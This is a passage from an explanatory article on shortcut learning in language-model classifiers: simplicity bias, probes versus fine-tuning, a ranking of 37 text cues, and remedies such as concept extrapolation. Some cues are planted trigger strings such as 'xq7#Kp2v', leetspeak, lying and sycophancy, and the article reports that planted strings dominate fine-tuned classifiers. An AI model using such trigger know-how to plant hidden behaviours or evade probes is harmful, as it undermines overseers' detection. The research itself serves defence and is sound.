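The principle behind description length also suggests why an easier cue should need less evidence. Suppose a learner prefers whichever rule gives the shortest total description of the training labels. A rule that takes K bits to describe and leaves h bits of uncertainty per example costs K + nh bits for n examples. The intended rule becomes the cheaper one when

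n > (K_intended − K_shortcut) / (h_shortcut − h_intended).

If the shortcut is right 90% of the time, it leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty per example, while a rule that is always right leaves none. An intended rule that takes 1,000 more bits to describe therefore saves more bits than it adds after about 2,100 examples, or about 12,400 if the shortcut is right 99% of the time. If the shortcut is always right, the longer rule saves nothing, however much data of the same kind is added.

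This calculation can describe what real networks do, even though they do not carry it out. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) builds a theory on the same principle to predict which cues a learner will use at each amount of data. On partly synthetic data sets, the predictions matched the learners' behavior outside the training distribution.

On this account, pretraining affects which rule a network learns by changing how hard each rule is to learn. A network with random weights has to build a representation of subjects and objects from the task's own examples, whereas a pretrained one may only need to connect an existing representation to the label. If pretraining makes the grammatical rule easier to learn than the surface rule, the network should learn the grammatical rule even when the task's examples contain no exceptions to the surface rule.

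### How much pretraining it takes

Lovering and colleagues also tested a network that had only pretrained word vectors, which represent each word separately as numbers. When trained on the intended cue in isolation, this network solved 11 of the 20 tasks, while BERT and T5 solved all 20. The difference supports part of this account.

To test the effect of the amount of pretraining, Warstadt and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa models on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the published RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. In one of their 20 tasks, every sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". After fine-tuning, they tested the models on conflict examples. They also repeated the fine-tuning with 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples replaced by ones that supported only the grammatical rule.

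| Words of pretraining text | Share of such examples at which the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | No full switch, even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Mixed results already at 0% |

The published RoBERTa was the only model in the study that usually relied on grammar rather than the presence of "the", even when the word predicted the label perfectly. It still often relied on other surface cues, particularly whether a sentence was in title case. Most of the models made little use of sentence length. The models differed in network size as well as the amount of text, because Warstadt and colleagues used smaller networks with the smaller collections to prevent overfitting.

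Most of the models with little pretraining had passed the control tests for grammatical cues. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent grammar early but come to prefer it much later. Lovering and colleagues' results suggest that pretraining may instead make grammatical cues easier to extract, without creating a separate preference for them, because a model can pass a control test but need thousands of examples to do so. Control tests that record only final accuracy cannot distinguish these explanations, but measuring description length at each stage of pretraining would help.

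### Tests on larger and newer models

The original failure is easy to reproduce. In *UNMASK*, an ordinary BERT classifier scores 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the conflict examples for lexical overlap. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a much larger model, on generated sentence pairs selected so that overlap predicted implication perfectly. Its accuracy on those conflict examples fell towards zero as training went on, so extensive pretraining did not protect this model from a perfect shortcut. Training on generated pairs without that selection did not consistently make the model worse.

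Models can also use grammar as a shortcut. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that current language models rely on correlations between a sentence's syntax and its subject area. Pretraining on text makes grammatical patterns easier for models to use, which helps only if the developer wants them to.

The ratio has also been useful outside ordinary fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies it to GPT-2 models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, on sentiment and toxicity tasks with ratios from 0.19 to 5.64. It finds the same bias toward more extractable features that Lovering and colleagues found.

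Mehri and Schütze (2026) provide the closest test on recent models in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took relations a model had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned the model on some places (Paris is "crab") without mentioning continents, then tested it on others, such as Munich. A model can fit the training examples by using the continent or by memorising each place's label, but only the continent helps it label Munich.

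A linear probe's accuracy at reading the original answer from a model's activations before fine-tuning correlated with the model's performance on the unseen cases. Across 70 relations, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.82 after controlling for how well the model could state the original fact, how common the subjects were in a large text collection, and the numbers of subjects and answers.

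A model's ability to state a fact was a weaker predictor, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.74. This resembles the lawyer and judge case, where having the information was not enough. The probe also helped predict individual mistakes. Among wrong answers on unseen cases, 21.5% matched one of the probe's top three answers, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among subjects.

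This is strong evidence that what a model can already extract easily affects what it learns from new examples. But the only alternative to the cue in this experiment is memorising, so the result supports only half of Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis. It doesn't show that a model choosing between two general rules learns the easier one.

Other recent results suggest that readability alone may not predict which cue a model follows. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) trained probes for the quality of service on restaurant reviews in which service and food were strongly correlated. Several methods of building the probe were almost equally accurate, but with Qwen2.5-7B, rewriting only the sentence about food moved the service score 54% to 83% of the way to the opposite class, depending on the method. The rank correlation between accuracy and this sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across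 settings, so more accurate probes were not consistently less sensitive to the food sentence. These results do not contradict those of Lovering and colleagues, who compared two cues under the same training method, because the probes here differed in how they read the same activations.

How a model is trained to use its features also matters. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) compares models fine-tuned with different scoring functions. Probes detect stylistic cues such as word length and punctuation equally well in all of them, but the models' performance differs by a factor of four. Similarly, Redwood Research's *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* finds that the size of a cue's effect on a model's activations is a better predictor of which cue a probe follows than of which cue a fine-tuned model follows.

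None of these correlations shows that making a cue easier to extract makes a language model rely on it. Some third property, such as how often the cue helps predict pretraining text, could affect both. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest first training a model on an intermediate task, such as parsing, to make grammar more extractable before training it on the task where both cues predict the label. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show in *Decodability is Not Causality* why an intervention is necessary even within a single trained model. They split a probe for true and false statements into smaller features and disabled selected ones. The features closest to the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's answers.

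Hermann and colleagues directly changed how available a cue was to image networks, and the networks' reliance on that cue changed with it. The closest equivalent for language models is Warstadt and colleagues' comparison of models with different amounts of pretraining, but more pretraining changes many things besides the extractability of one grammatical cue.

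## Ranking 37 text features by which one a classifier follows

Lovering and colleagues always paired a grammatical rule with a surface cue, so their results do not rank all the cues in a single list. In 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested 37 text cues against one another in nearly every possible pair. The Spanish code and English prose come from this study.

Each cue has two values, such as Spanish and English, so any two cues form a grid of four cells.

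| Group | Cues | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4 | Contains code or does not; full of specific numbers or has none |
| Style and voice | 11 | Spanish or English; confident or hedged; first person or impersonal |
| Discourse and structure | 6 | Questions or statements; tells a story or explains; argues for a position or stays neutral |
| Content and behaviour | 7 | Makes a false claim or stays accurate; medical or everyday subject; refuses a request or complies |
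| Triggers | 9 | All capitals or normal case; leetspeak or normal spelling; contains the string "xq7#Kp2v" or does not |

Leetspeak here means replacing the letters a, e, i, o and s with the digits 4, 3, 1, 0 and 5. The 37 cues form 666 pairs, and the researchers could build a valid grid for 663 of them.

The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages. For each topic, such as how diet affects mood, the researchers asked it for a passage with specified values of both cues. A short program applied some of the cues, including leetspeak and the planted strings. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judged each cue separately to check that the passage had the intended values. Both classes used the same pool of topics so that the topic would not predict the label. When the subject was itself the cue, the researchers used matched versions of each topic, such as reopening a blocked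 artery and reopening a clogged drain.

The researchers matched passage lengths in the conflict cells but not in the training cells. A classifier could therefore have learned length as a third cue, but length would not help it tell the two conflict cells apart.

They trained every pair in both orientations, for a total of 1,326 contests. The conflict examples of one orientation, such as Spanish prose and English code, are the training examples of the other. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, an open language model with 1.7 billion parameters.

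### Three classifiers from one model

The fine-tuning prompt contains the passage, then a statement that it belongs to either category X or category Y, then a request for a single letter. The prompt gives no hint of what the categories mean. The researchers fine-tuned all the model's weights to produce the right letter.

They also trained two kinds of linear probe on the original model. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has a separate set of activations for each one. The passage-averaged probe uses the mean activations over all the tokens in the passage, without the question. The decision-token probe uses only the activations at the last token of the full prompt, where the model is about to answer with a letter. By then, the model has already gathered information from the passage into those activations.

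### From conflict examples to a strength

To score a contest between cues A and B, the researchers measure the log-odds of the answer that A implies, in each of the two conflict cells, and take the mean:

D(A, B) = ½ (log-odds for A's answer in one cell + log-odds for A's answer in the other).

Suppose a classifier has learned to answer X for Spanish code and Y for English prose. On Spanish prose it favours X by 6 nats, and on English code it favours Y by 4 nats. Language implies X in the first case and Y in the second, so the classifier follows language in both, and the score is the average, (6 + 4)/2 = 5 nats. If it had followed the code/prose cue equally strongly, the score would be −5.

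Averaging the two cells removes any general preference for one letter. A classifier that adds 1 nat to X on every passage gains 1 nat for language on Spanish prose and loses 1 nat on English code. A classifier that answers X to everything, however confidently, therefore scores zero.

The result can depend on averaging log-odds rather than probabilities. If the log-odds of the answer predicted by language are +10 nats in one cell and −2 nats in the other, their mean is +4 nats, which clearly favours language. The corresponding probabilities are about 99.995% and 12%, which average only 56%. Such cases seem to be uncommon, since the median gap between the two cells was 1.3 nats and the mean gap was 1.8. Neither the strengths nor the overlap of the cues in the activations helped predict which cell would follow the winning cue more decisively.

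They then give each cue a strength s, chosen so that

D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B).

If language has a strength of 9 and code a strength of 4, the classifier should follow language by 5 nats. Only the difference matters, so strengths of 109 and 104 would give the same prediction. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since each player has one rating and the expected result depends on the difference between the two.

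The fit minimises the sum of the squared errors in the predicted margins. If every cue met every other cue, and the strengths averaged zero, each strength would simply be the sum of that cue's margins divided by the number of cues. Take three cues with invented results: language beats code by 5 nats, code beats hedging by 3, and language beats hedging by 9. The strengths are then

- language: (5 + 9)/3 = 4.67
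- code: (−5 + 3)/3 = −0.67
- hedging: (−3 − 9)/3 = −4.

The strengths predict margins of 5.33, 3.33 and 8.67. No set of strengths could exactly match the actual margins of 5, 3 and 9, because the first two would have to add up to the third.

### Why held-out contests matter

The strengths are calculated from the contests, so it would be circular to say that language beat code because language is stronger. To test the strengths, the researchers left out one pair of features at a time, fitted the strengths to all the other pairs, and predicted the missing result.

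This prediction could easily have failed. The winner might have depended on the particular pair, as in rock-paper-scissors. Language's results against the other 35 cues would then have revealed little about its result against code. There are also far fewer strengths than results, since one of the 37 strengths can be set freely, leaving 36 numbers to account for 663 pairs.

| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
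|---|---|---|
| Fit to the held-out margins (1 is perfect) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| A beats C, when A beats B and B beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

The strengths therefore predicted the wrong winner in about 50 of the 663 pairs for fine-tuning and about 23 for the probe. Some of those pairs were probably near-ties, where a second training run can produce a different winner.

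The figures in the last row would be around 50% if the winner of each contest were random. That row tests only whether the cues form a consistent order, but the strengths also require the margins to add up. If A beats B by 5 nats and B beats C by 3, A should beat C by 8. A margin of 1 nat would fit the order but be far from that prediction. The fit to the held-out margins is therefore the better test of the scale, and it is good but not perfect. The relationship between predicted and measured margins also departed slightly from a straight line when the differences were large, especially for the probe.

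Simpler explanations did much worse. Passage length predicted the winner with a score of 0.53, and topic and paragraph layout each scored 0.50, the same as guessing. A predictor based only on which words appear scored about 0.67, which the researchers attribute to pairs with very different vocabularies, such as Spanish and English or code and prose.

Each cue in a held-out pair still appears in about 35 other contests, so the method can predict new pairings of familiar cues but not the strength of a cue that has never been in a contest. Predicting that would require some property of the cue that can be measured beforehand.

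### Why a probe follows the larger activation difference

Such a property exists for the passage-averaged probe, and a short calculation explains why it works. Let b be the mean activation over all four cells. Spanish changes it by u and English by −u, while code changes it by v and prose by −v. If the two effects add, the mean activations of the cells are as follows.

| | Contains code | Prose only |
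|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | b + u + v | b + u − v |
| **English** | b − u + v | b − u − v |

The nearest-centroid classifier is a simple linear probe that assigns each passage to the class with the nearer mean. After training on Spanish code and English prose, its weights point in the direction u + v, from the English prose mean to the Spanish code mean. Its boundary passes through b, the midpoint between the two means. The score for a passage with activation x is therefore (u + v) · (x − b), and a positive score means "code".

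For the average passage of Spanish prose, x − b is u − v, so the score is

(u + v) · (u − v) = |u|² − u·v + v·u − |v|² = |u|² − |v|².

The two middle terms cancel, so the score doesn't depend on whether the cues point in similar directions. If u is longer than v, the score is positive and the probe predicts "code", as the language rule would. For English code the score is negated, so the probe predicts "prose", again matching the language rule.

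The squared lengths of u and v act as the strengths of the two cues. If u has length 3 and v has length 2, language is stronger by 9 − 4 = 5.

Reversing the correlation does not change the result. A probe trained on Spanish prose and English code has weights in the direction u − v, so its score for Spanish code is (u − v) · (u + v), which is again 5.

The score so far is in units of squared activation rather than nats. The researchers used a logistic probe, which learns probabilities, with a strong penalty on large weights. If the penalty is (λ/2)|w|² for weights w, and the classes are the same size, the weights end up close to (u + v)/(2λ) when λ is large. The margin in nats is then

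(|u|² − |v|²) / (2λ).

The factor 1/(2λ) is the same for every pair, so a cue contributes the same amount whichever cue it is paired with. This is why one number per cue can work. With a weaker penalty, the factor would be smaller for classes that lie further apart, which may be related to the bend at large differences.

The effects of two cues may not be additive. For example, Spanish code may change the activations in a way that neither Spanish nor code does alone. We can allow for this by adding a vector q to the cells for Spanish code and English prose and subtracting it from the other two. Any four cell means can be written in this form. The midpoint between the training classes moves to b + q, and the scores for both conflict cells shift by −2q · (u + v). This shift favours language in one cell and code in the other, so a nearest-centroid probe's average margin is still |u|² − |v|².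 The average margin is also unchanged in the other orientation.

The calculation therefore relies less on additive effects than it first appears to. However, a ranking requires the length of u to stay about the same whichever cue is paired with language. The algebra does not guarantee this, but the consistency of the probe's results suggests that it roughly holds.

The researchers measured each cue's effect on the averaged activations, balancing the other cue so that it cancelled out. This doesn't require the two cues to compete, so it avoids the circularity of inferring a cue's strength from whether the classifier followed it. The measured effect closely tracked probe strength, even for odd cues such as all capitals, leetspeak and the random string.

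It also helps explain why leetspeak and language rank near the top. Suppose a cue changes the activations of each affected token by a vector d and affects a share f of the tokens. The averaged change is fd, and the strength is proportional to f²|d|². If two cues change individual tokens equally, but one affects every token and the other only a tenth of them, the first is a hundred times as strong. Spanish and leetspeak affect most of the passage, while a random string appears in only one place. In a real model the string also changes the activations of later tokens, so the contrast is less extreme. A false claim may also occupy only one sentence, and lying was among the lowest-ranked cues.

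These results describe averages, and individual passages vary. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* gives an example from real text. A passage-averaged probe was trained to identify people's professions from short biographies in which gender and profession matched perfectly. On test data where the two were unrelated, the probe was right 63% of the time, compared with 93% for a probe trained on data without the correlation. If the test data contained the four combinations of gender and profession in equal numbers, a probe that followed gender alone would have scored 50%. A probe that was right on every biography that fit the training pattern would have needed to get 26% of the others right to reach 63%. So the probe relied more on gender, but profession still decided some of its answers.

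### Why fine-tuning produces a different order

The averaged activation difference predicted a feature's strength much less accurately for fine-tuned models, where the rank correlation was 0.63. The planted words and strings were especially strong in fine-tuning relative to their effect on the activations.

How well probe strength predicts fine-tuning strength depends heavily on which cues are in the set. In an earlier round with 21 cues, the rank correlation between the two was 0.87. With all 37 cues it fell to 0.63, because the two methods disagreed most about the triggers and safety-related cues that the researchers had added. The correlation between the two methods' margins in individual contests was 0.52.

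The researchers could not establish why the methods differ, but they suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws information from particular earlier tokens when it processes a later one. With averaging, a string that takes up 5 of 150 tokens would have, by the formula above, only 1/900 of the strength of a cue that changed every token to the same degree. Fine-tuning can instead adjust the weights so that the last token attends to the string and largely ignores the other 145 tokens. The string is also always identical, so it should be easier to look for than a lie, which takes a different form in each passage.

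The measurements at the decision token fit this explanation. When the researchers measured the activation difference there instead of averaging it over the passage, its rank correlation with fine-tuning strength rose from 0.63 to 0.85. Decision-token probes on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B also correlated more strongly with the fine-tuning ranking of the original Qwen3-1.7B, at 0.86 to 0.89, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 for passage-averaged probes.

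These measurements come from models before fine-tuning, so they suggest that activations can help predict which cue a model will learn to use, if they are read at the right token. But a correlation across 37 cues does not show that attention causes the difference. Activations at the decision token could also predict better simply because fine-tuning trains the model's output at that token.

Probe strength also depends on the layer. Most cues kept their rank from layer to layer, but language was fairly strong in the early layers, weak in the middle ones and strongest near the end. Code fell in rank between the early and late layers. Whether a passage argues for a position ranked low in the early and late layers and near the top in the middle. One plausible reason is that the middle layers deal more with meaning and less with the particular words the model reads or produces. Two probes trained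 on the same passages could therefore follow different cues because they read different layers.

### When one number per cue is not enough

If the classifier always followed the stronger of two features, it would follow the same one however their values were matched. In fine-tuning, this was not true of some pairs. The model learned to classify by mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones were sad, but by confidence when confident passages were sad and hedged ones were happy. No pair of strengths can predict both results, because mood would have to be both stronger and weaker than confidence.

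The same reversal occurred when sycophancy competed with hedging or parentheses, and when argumentative structure competed with a planted string. Cues that reversed usually had effects on the activations that were more correlated than most. But some correlated pairs showed no large difference between orientations, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict which pairs would reverse.

Probes almost never behaved like this, as expected from the calculation above. The terms in u·v cancel on the conflict examples but not on the training examples. Suppose the two vectors have lengths 3 and 2 and are 60 degrees apart, so that u·v is 3. The squared length of u + v is then 9 + 4 + 6 = 19, and that of u − v is 9 + 4 − 6 = 7, so the two training classes are further apart in one orientation than in the other. This doesn't change which feature a nearest-centroid probe follows. Fine-tuning changes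 the activations during training, so a different starting separation could lead it to a different rule, though nobody has shown that this happened with mood and confidence.

When two cues were about equally strong, around 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same letter to almost every passage. Among the other runs, models trained on the same data sometimes learned different cues.

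The researchers report that these models gave nearly all inputs the same answer and were no more accurate than chance, so the training had failed. The conflict examples alone would not show this, because the rule that requires both Spanish and code also fits the training set and could produce a constant answer on them. A failed model scores about zero in its contest, as would a model that weighs the two cues equally, so a failed run can make two cues look evenly matched when they are not. A score near zero in fine-tuning is therefore ambiguous unless one also looks at each cell separately.

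The ranking comes from tests with two competing cues, and it did not fully extend to tests with more. With six cues, probes and fine-tuned models agreed only partly, and how much they agreed depended on the layer the probe used. This is a serious limitation because natural data usually contain many correlated properties.

### Other models and other ways of asking

The probe ranking was almost the same in every model the researchers compared. The rankings from four larger models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 with the ranking from Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-32B has 19 times as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B, and Llama and OLMo come from other developers and had different training data. Fine-tuning rankings agreed less closely. Their correlations with the Qwen3-1.7B ranking were 0.92 for Qwen3-8B, 0.87 for OLMo, 0.86 for Llama and 0.82 for Qwen3-32B,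 the largest model.

These comparisons used 100 pairs rather than 663. Spread over 37 cues, 100 pairs give each cue only five or six contests, and the researchers warn that the uncertainty in the fine-tuning figures is wide. The difference between 0.82 and 0.92 is therefore weak evidence that the ranking changes with size. The write-up also describes the comparison in one place as using the earlier set of 21 cues, but elsewhere as using all 37.

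Changing the form of the question had little effect. With the passage and question in chat format, the fine-tuned model followed the same cue in 91 of 100 pairs. Most of the disagreements were near-ties or involved the random string. The model also largely followed the same cues when the labels were M and N or yes and no, and when it answered in its own words. Most of the winning cues also won in reward models and trained behaviours.

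The researchers also tried placing labelled examples in the prompt, without changing any weights. Over 32 pairs, the resulting order had a rank correlation of about 0.63 with the order from fine-tuning, but the margins were about a sixth as large. A model of this size could barely do the task that way, so the test is weak evidence about how larger models use examples in a prompt.

Agreement among models is evidence that the ranking isn't specific to one network. But every model classified passages from the same pipeline, so a flaw in the passages would affect all the models in the same way.

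### Doubts about the passages

The study author's biggest concern is the data pipeline. The author read some of the passages and found them reasonable, but did not check them extensively.

A flaw there could change the strengths without anyone noticing, because the design assumes that both cues predict the training label perfectly. Suppose the model writing the passages left a clear falsehood out of 10% of those meant to contain one, and the model checking them missed every omission. Lying would then give the right label for 95% of the training passages, while a cue such as first-person voice gave it for all of them. The classifier would favor voice over lying partly because voice predicted the label better. A program inserts the triggers, so they can't fail in this way, which may give them an advantage over cues that one language model writes and another checks.

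Even with perfect labels, a cue's measured strength depends on how these passages express it. A passage counts as lying only if it contains at least one clearly false claim, and as sycophantic only if the reply never corrects the user's mistake. With other definitions or another writer, the same cue could affect more or less of the text. The ranking is therefore best read as an order of 37 specified ways of writing, and the positions of broad concepts such as deception are less certain than those of leetspeak or all capitals.

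Another reason for caution is that AI systems wrote most of the code and ran the experiments, often misunderstanding their instructions. The human author designed all the experiments and wrote the report. They also checked the designs and baselines, ran an automated review, and confirmed by spot checks that the published code reproduced the main numbers, but did not review the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right.

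A calculation, a direct measurement and results from five models support the finding that a probe follows the cue with the larger activation difference. Many contests support the claim that fine-tuned models also follow a largely consistent order, though the exact margins are less certain. The attention explanation for why planted strings succeed is still a guess, as is any explanation of why some pairs reverse.

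## Getting a classifier to learn the intended cue

When the two classes are Spanish code and English prose, the simplest ways to steer a classifier towards the intended cue are to find some English code or to tell the model what the labels mean. Sometimes a developer can do neither, for instance because the examples of each class come from different sources, and every labelled example they can get fits both cues.

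The study that ranked the 37 text cues tested four remedies of the first kind, each meant to get the classifier to learn a cue with lower measured strength rather than one with higher strength.

### Naming the cue in the prompt

In the main contests, the researchers told the model only that a passage belonged to category X or category Y. In this test, their prompt described one of the two competing cues. For numerical density, they told the model to judge how many specific figures the passage used, ignore everything else, and answer X for a passage full of figures or Y for one with essentially none. They tested both cues this way in all 663 pairs and compared each result with the result from a similar prompt that named no cue.

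Fine-tuned models moved towards the named cue in the large majority of these 1,326 tests. They usually did so even when the other cue had been stronger, which is the case a developer cares about. But the shift can be too small to change which cue the classifier follows. If language leads code by 8 nats and an instruction naming code shifts the balance by 5, the classifier still follows language.

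The instruction probably works because a model that can follow it already gives X more probability on passages full of figures before any training. The intended rule then fits some of the labels from the first step, which leaves less error for the shortcut to reduce. In Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model than the one in the main experiments, naming the intended cue worked well even for lying.

Naming the intended cue in the instruction hardly affected probes. The researchers put the instruction before the passage so that it could affect how the model processed each word. It changed the model's answer but barely changed the activations on the passage. A passage-averaged probe follows the cue that changes the average activations more, so an instruction can help only by altering how much each cue changes them.

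### Making the cue more obvious

The second remedy was to intensify the losing cue, which was possible for 33 of the 37 cues. Capitalisation, for example, couldn't be intensified because the passages were already in capitals. For lying, the researchers made every sentence a blatant falsehood. One passage attributed the tides to clockwork engines under the Atlantic. A classifier trained on lying and emotional tone together still labelled that passage by its flat tone, with a margin of 5.6 nats.

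| Classifier | Contests | Average shift towards the intensified cue |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | All | 0.22 nats |
| Fine-tuned model | All | 3.7 nats |
| Fine-tuned model | Clear winner | 2.2 nats |
| Fine-tuned model | Medium gap | 4.4 nats |
| Fine-tuned model | Near-tie | 6.7 nats |

For fine-tuned models, the shift changed which cue won in 58% of near-ties but in none of the decisive contests, which had gaps of 10 to 30 nats. For probes, it changed the winner in only one contest in 663.

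Some near-ties might have changed winners anyway, since the winner can differ between training runs. The researchers intensified whichever cue had lost, and a cue that lost narrowly by chance will tend to do better on a second run. A fair comparison would retrain the same pairs without intensifying either cue.

The tiny effect on probes is more surprising. By the earlier formula, a cue's strength for a passage-averaged probe grows with the square of the share of tokens it affects, so spreading falsehood from one sentence in six to all six should multiply its strength by 36. The gain may be small because many cues, such as first-person voice, already ran through the whole passage. Other cues may change the activations so little that even a large multiple of their effect is still small.

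### Adding conflict examples

Counterexamples are passages from the two conflict cells labelled according to the intended cue, such as English code labelled "code" and Spanish prose labelled "prose". The researchers found that, in both fine-tuning and probing, whether the classifier learned the intended cue depended on the number of counterexamples rather than their share of the training set.

One explanation is based on description length. A classifier that keeps the shortcut has to store the exceptions separately, and the number of bits this takes depends mostly on how many exceptions there are. The table shows how many bits are needed to record which examples are exceptions.

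| Training examples | Exceptions | Share | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 469 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 808 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 4,690 |

To keep the shortcut, a classifier has to memorise the exceptions to it. If the number of exceptions stays at 100 but their share of the training set falls to a tenth, it has to memorise somewhat more, because the exceptions are harder to locate in a larger set. Ten times as many exceptions at the same share require ten times as much memorisation. This applies to a fixed training set that the classifier can memorise. When every step uses fresh examples, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, the share of exceptions determines how strongly training pushes the classifier towards the intended rule.

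The nearest-centroid calculation gives a different answer for probes. Suppose language changes the activations by a vector of length 3 and code by one of length 2, at right angles. A nearest-centroid probe then switches to code only when counterexamples make up more than

½ (1 − 2²/3²) = 28%

of the training set, whatever its size. The measured probes did not behave this way, so they probably gave exceptions more weight than simple averaging does.

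For models trained on preferences, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* proposes a related remedy that uses pairs of equally good answers.

The fourth remedy was to add one of the two conflict cells to the training data. For example, the researchers might train on Spanish code, English prose and English code, then test on Spanish prose. Adding the third cell moved nearly every pair 10 to 20 nats towards the intended cue, and the classifier labelled the fourth cell correctly in 69% of cases. The remedy failed systematically when the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7 nats, roughly where one would expect a shift of that size to be too small. Most of the failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying. The third cell also barely helped when the shortcut was leetspeak or another change to the whole text.

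The third cell helps because English code and English prose differ only in content, so the classifier must use content to separate them. But it can still use language as well. The rule "answer 'code' if the passage is Spanish or contains code" fits all three cells but misclassifies Spanish prose.

A nearest-centroid probe can learn something close to this rule. Let u and v be the changes that language and code make to the activations, again at right angles. With three cells of equal size, the mean of the "code" class is b + v and the mean of the "prose" class is b − u − v. The score for Spanish prose is then

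(u + 2v) · (1.5u − v) = 1.5|u|² − 2|v|².

The probe classifies Spanish prose by language if |u|² is more than 4/3 times |v|². Without the third cell, it would do so whenever |u|² was larger than |v|². If |u|² is between 4/3 and 4 times |v|², the probe labels the English code correctly and the Spanish prose incorrectly, so a developer who checked only the three cells in the training set would see no errors.

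### Finding conflict examples that are already there

Developers may already have conflict examples without knowing it. MultiNLI, for example, has 261 sentence pairs in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the first does not imply the second. *UNMASK* automates the search for conflict examples. It gives a language model 5,000 training examples without their labels and asks for surface patterns, each written as a test a computer can run. It keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another.

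A pattern that predicts the label in the data may still have no effect on the classifier. *UNMASK* therefore uses a language model to remove the pattern from individual examples while preserving their meaning, then checks whether the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. On MultiNLI, this test confirmed 9 of 10 candidate patterns for BERT but only 6 for RoBERTa.

The same tests then sort the training examples into balanced groups for retraining the last layer. This retraining raised accuracy on McCoy and colleagues' conflict examples by up to 12.6 percentage points. On CivilComments, it gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%, the same as Kirichenko and colleagues got with human-labelled groups.

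*UNMASK* needs examples that contain the pattern but don't have the label the pattern predicts. The set of Spanish code and English prose has none. One of *UNMASK*'s optional filters also discards any pattern that covers nearly all of a class, on the assumption that the pattern is part of the label's definition, so it would discard a perfect shortcut too.

### When every labelled example fits both rules

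More data of the same kind would not help. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a version of this for training data collected under several different conditions, called environments. If the shortcut behaves the same way in every environment, the intended cue can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. The theory also predicts that a few very different environments can be more informative than many similar ones.

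Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI and his colleagues propose learning both rules and then asking a person which was meant. They illustrate this with photographs of faces. In the labelled set, every smiling face has HAPPY written across it, and every other face has SAD. The classifier later receives a smiling face marked SAD.

An ordinary network would probably classify the photographs by the word rather than the smile, because the word is more prominent. That would be correct if the developer wanted to read text in images but wrong if the developer wanted to recognise emotions, and the labelled photographs don't show which was intended. Armstrong proposes that the system produce one classifier for expressions and another for words, find a photograph on which they disagree, and ask a person to label it. This label is more useful than an ordinary one because it also shows how to classify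 every other photograph on which the two classifiers disagree.

The system also gets unlabelled photographs to help it learn both rules. Some are conflict examples, which show that smiles and the word HAPPY can occur separately. The mix rate is the share of conflict examples among the unlabelled photographs, and a lower mix rate makes the task harder. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation* scores a method by the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers exceed 90% accuracy, and by average performance at mix rates from 0% to 30%. Two copies of the word classifier would average 75% on a balanced test, with 100% on words and 50% on expressions, so a score of 75% is little evidence that a method has learned both rules.

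Unlabelled data can also expose a rule the developer didn't suspect. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation* describes a classifier that was meant to classify photographs of tanks but seemed to have learned brightness instead. New unlabelled photographs revealed this, and the algorithm also used them to generate a second classifier, which labelled them correctly.

### Training two classifiers to disagree

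Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, turn the proposal into an algorithm. ACE stands for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. In their experiments, one network has two output layers, called heads, and each head gives its own answer. Suppose p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two heads give to "happy". Training repeats these steps:

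1. Train both heads on a batch of labelled photographs, using the same labels for both.
2. For each photograph in an unlabelled batch, compute the probability that the heads disagree in each direction, p₁(1 − p₂) and (1 − p₁)p₂.
3. For each direction, select the k photographs with the highest probability of that disagreement. Call these sets A and B.
4. Train the heads to disagree more confidently on the selected photographs, and leave the others alone.

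The loss for the last step is

average over A of [−ln p₁ − ln(1 − p₂)] + average over B of [−ln(1 − p₁) − ln p₂].

The total loss is the labelled loss plus a multiple of this one. If the first head gives a photograph a 60% probability of "happy" and the second gives it 30%, the probability that only the first predicts "happy" is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the probability that only the second does is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. If 0.42 is among the highest values, training pushes the first head towards "happy" and the second away from it. Small differences between the heads, which at first come from their random starting weights, can grow into two distinct rules this way.

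The developer sets k by choosing a lower bound on the mix rate. With a bound of 10% and batches of 64 unlabelled photographs, ACE selects three in each direction. In most of the experiments, k starts at zero and rises gradually during training.

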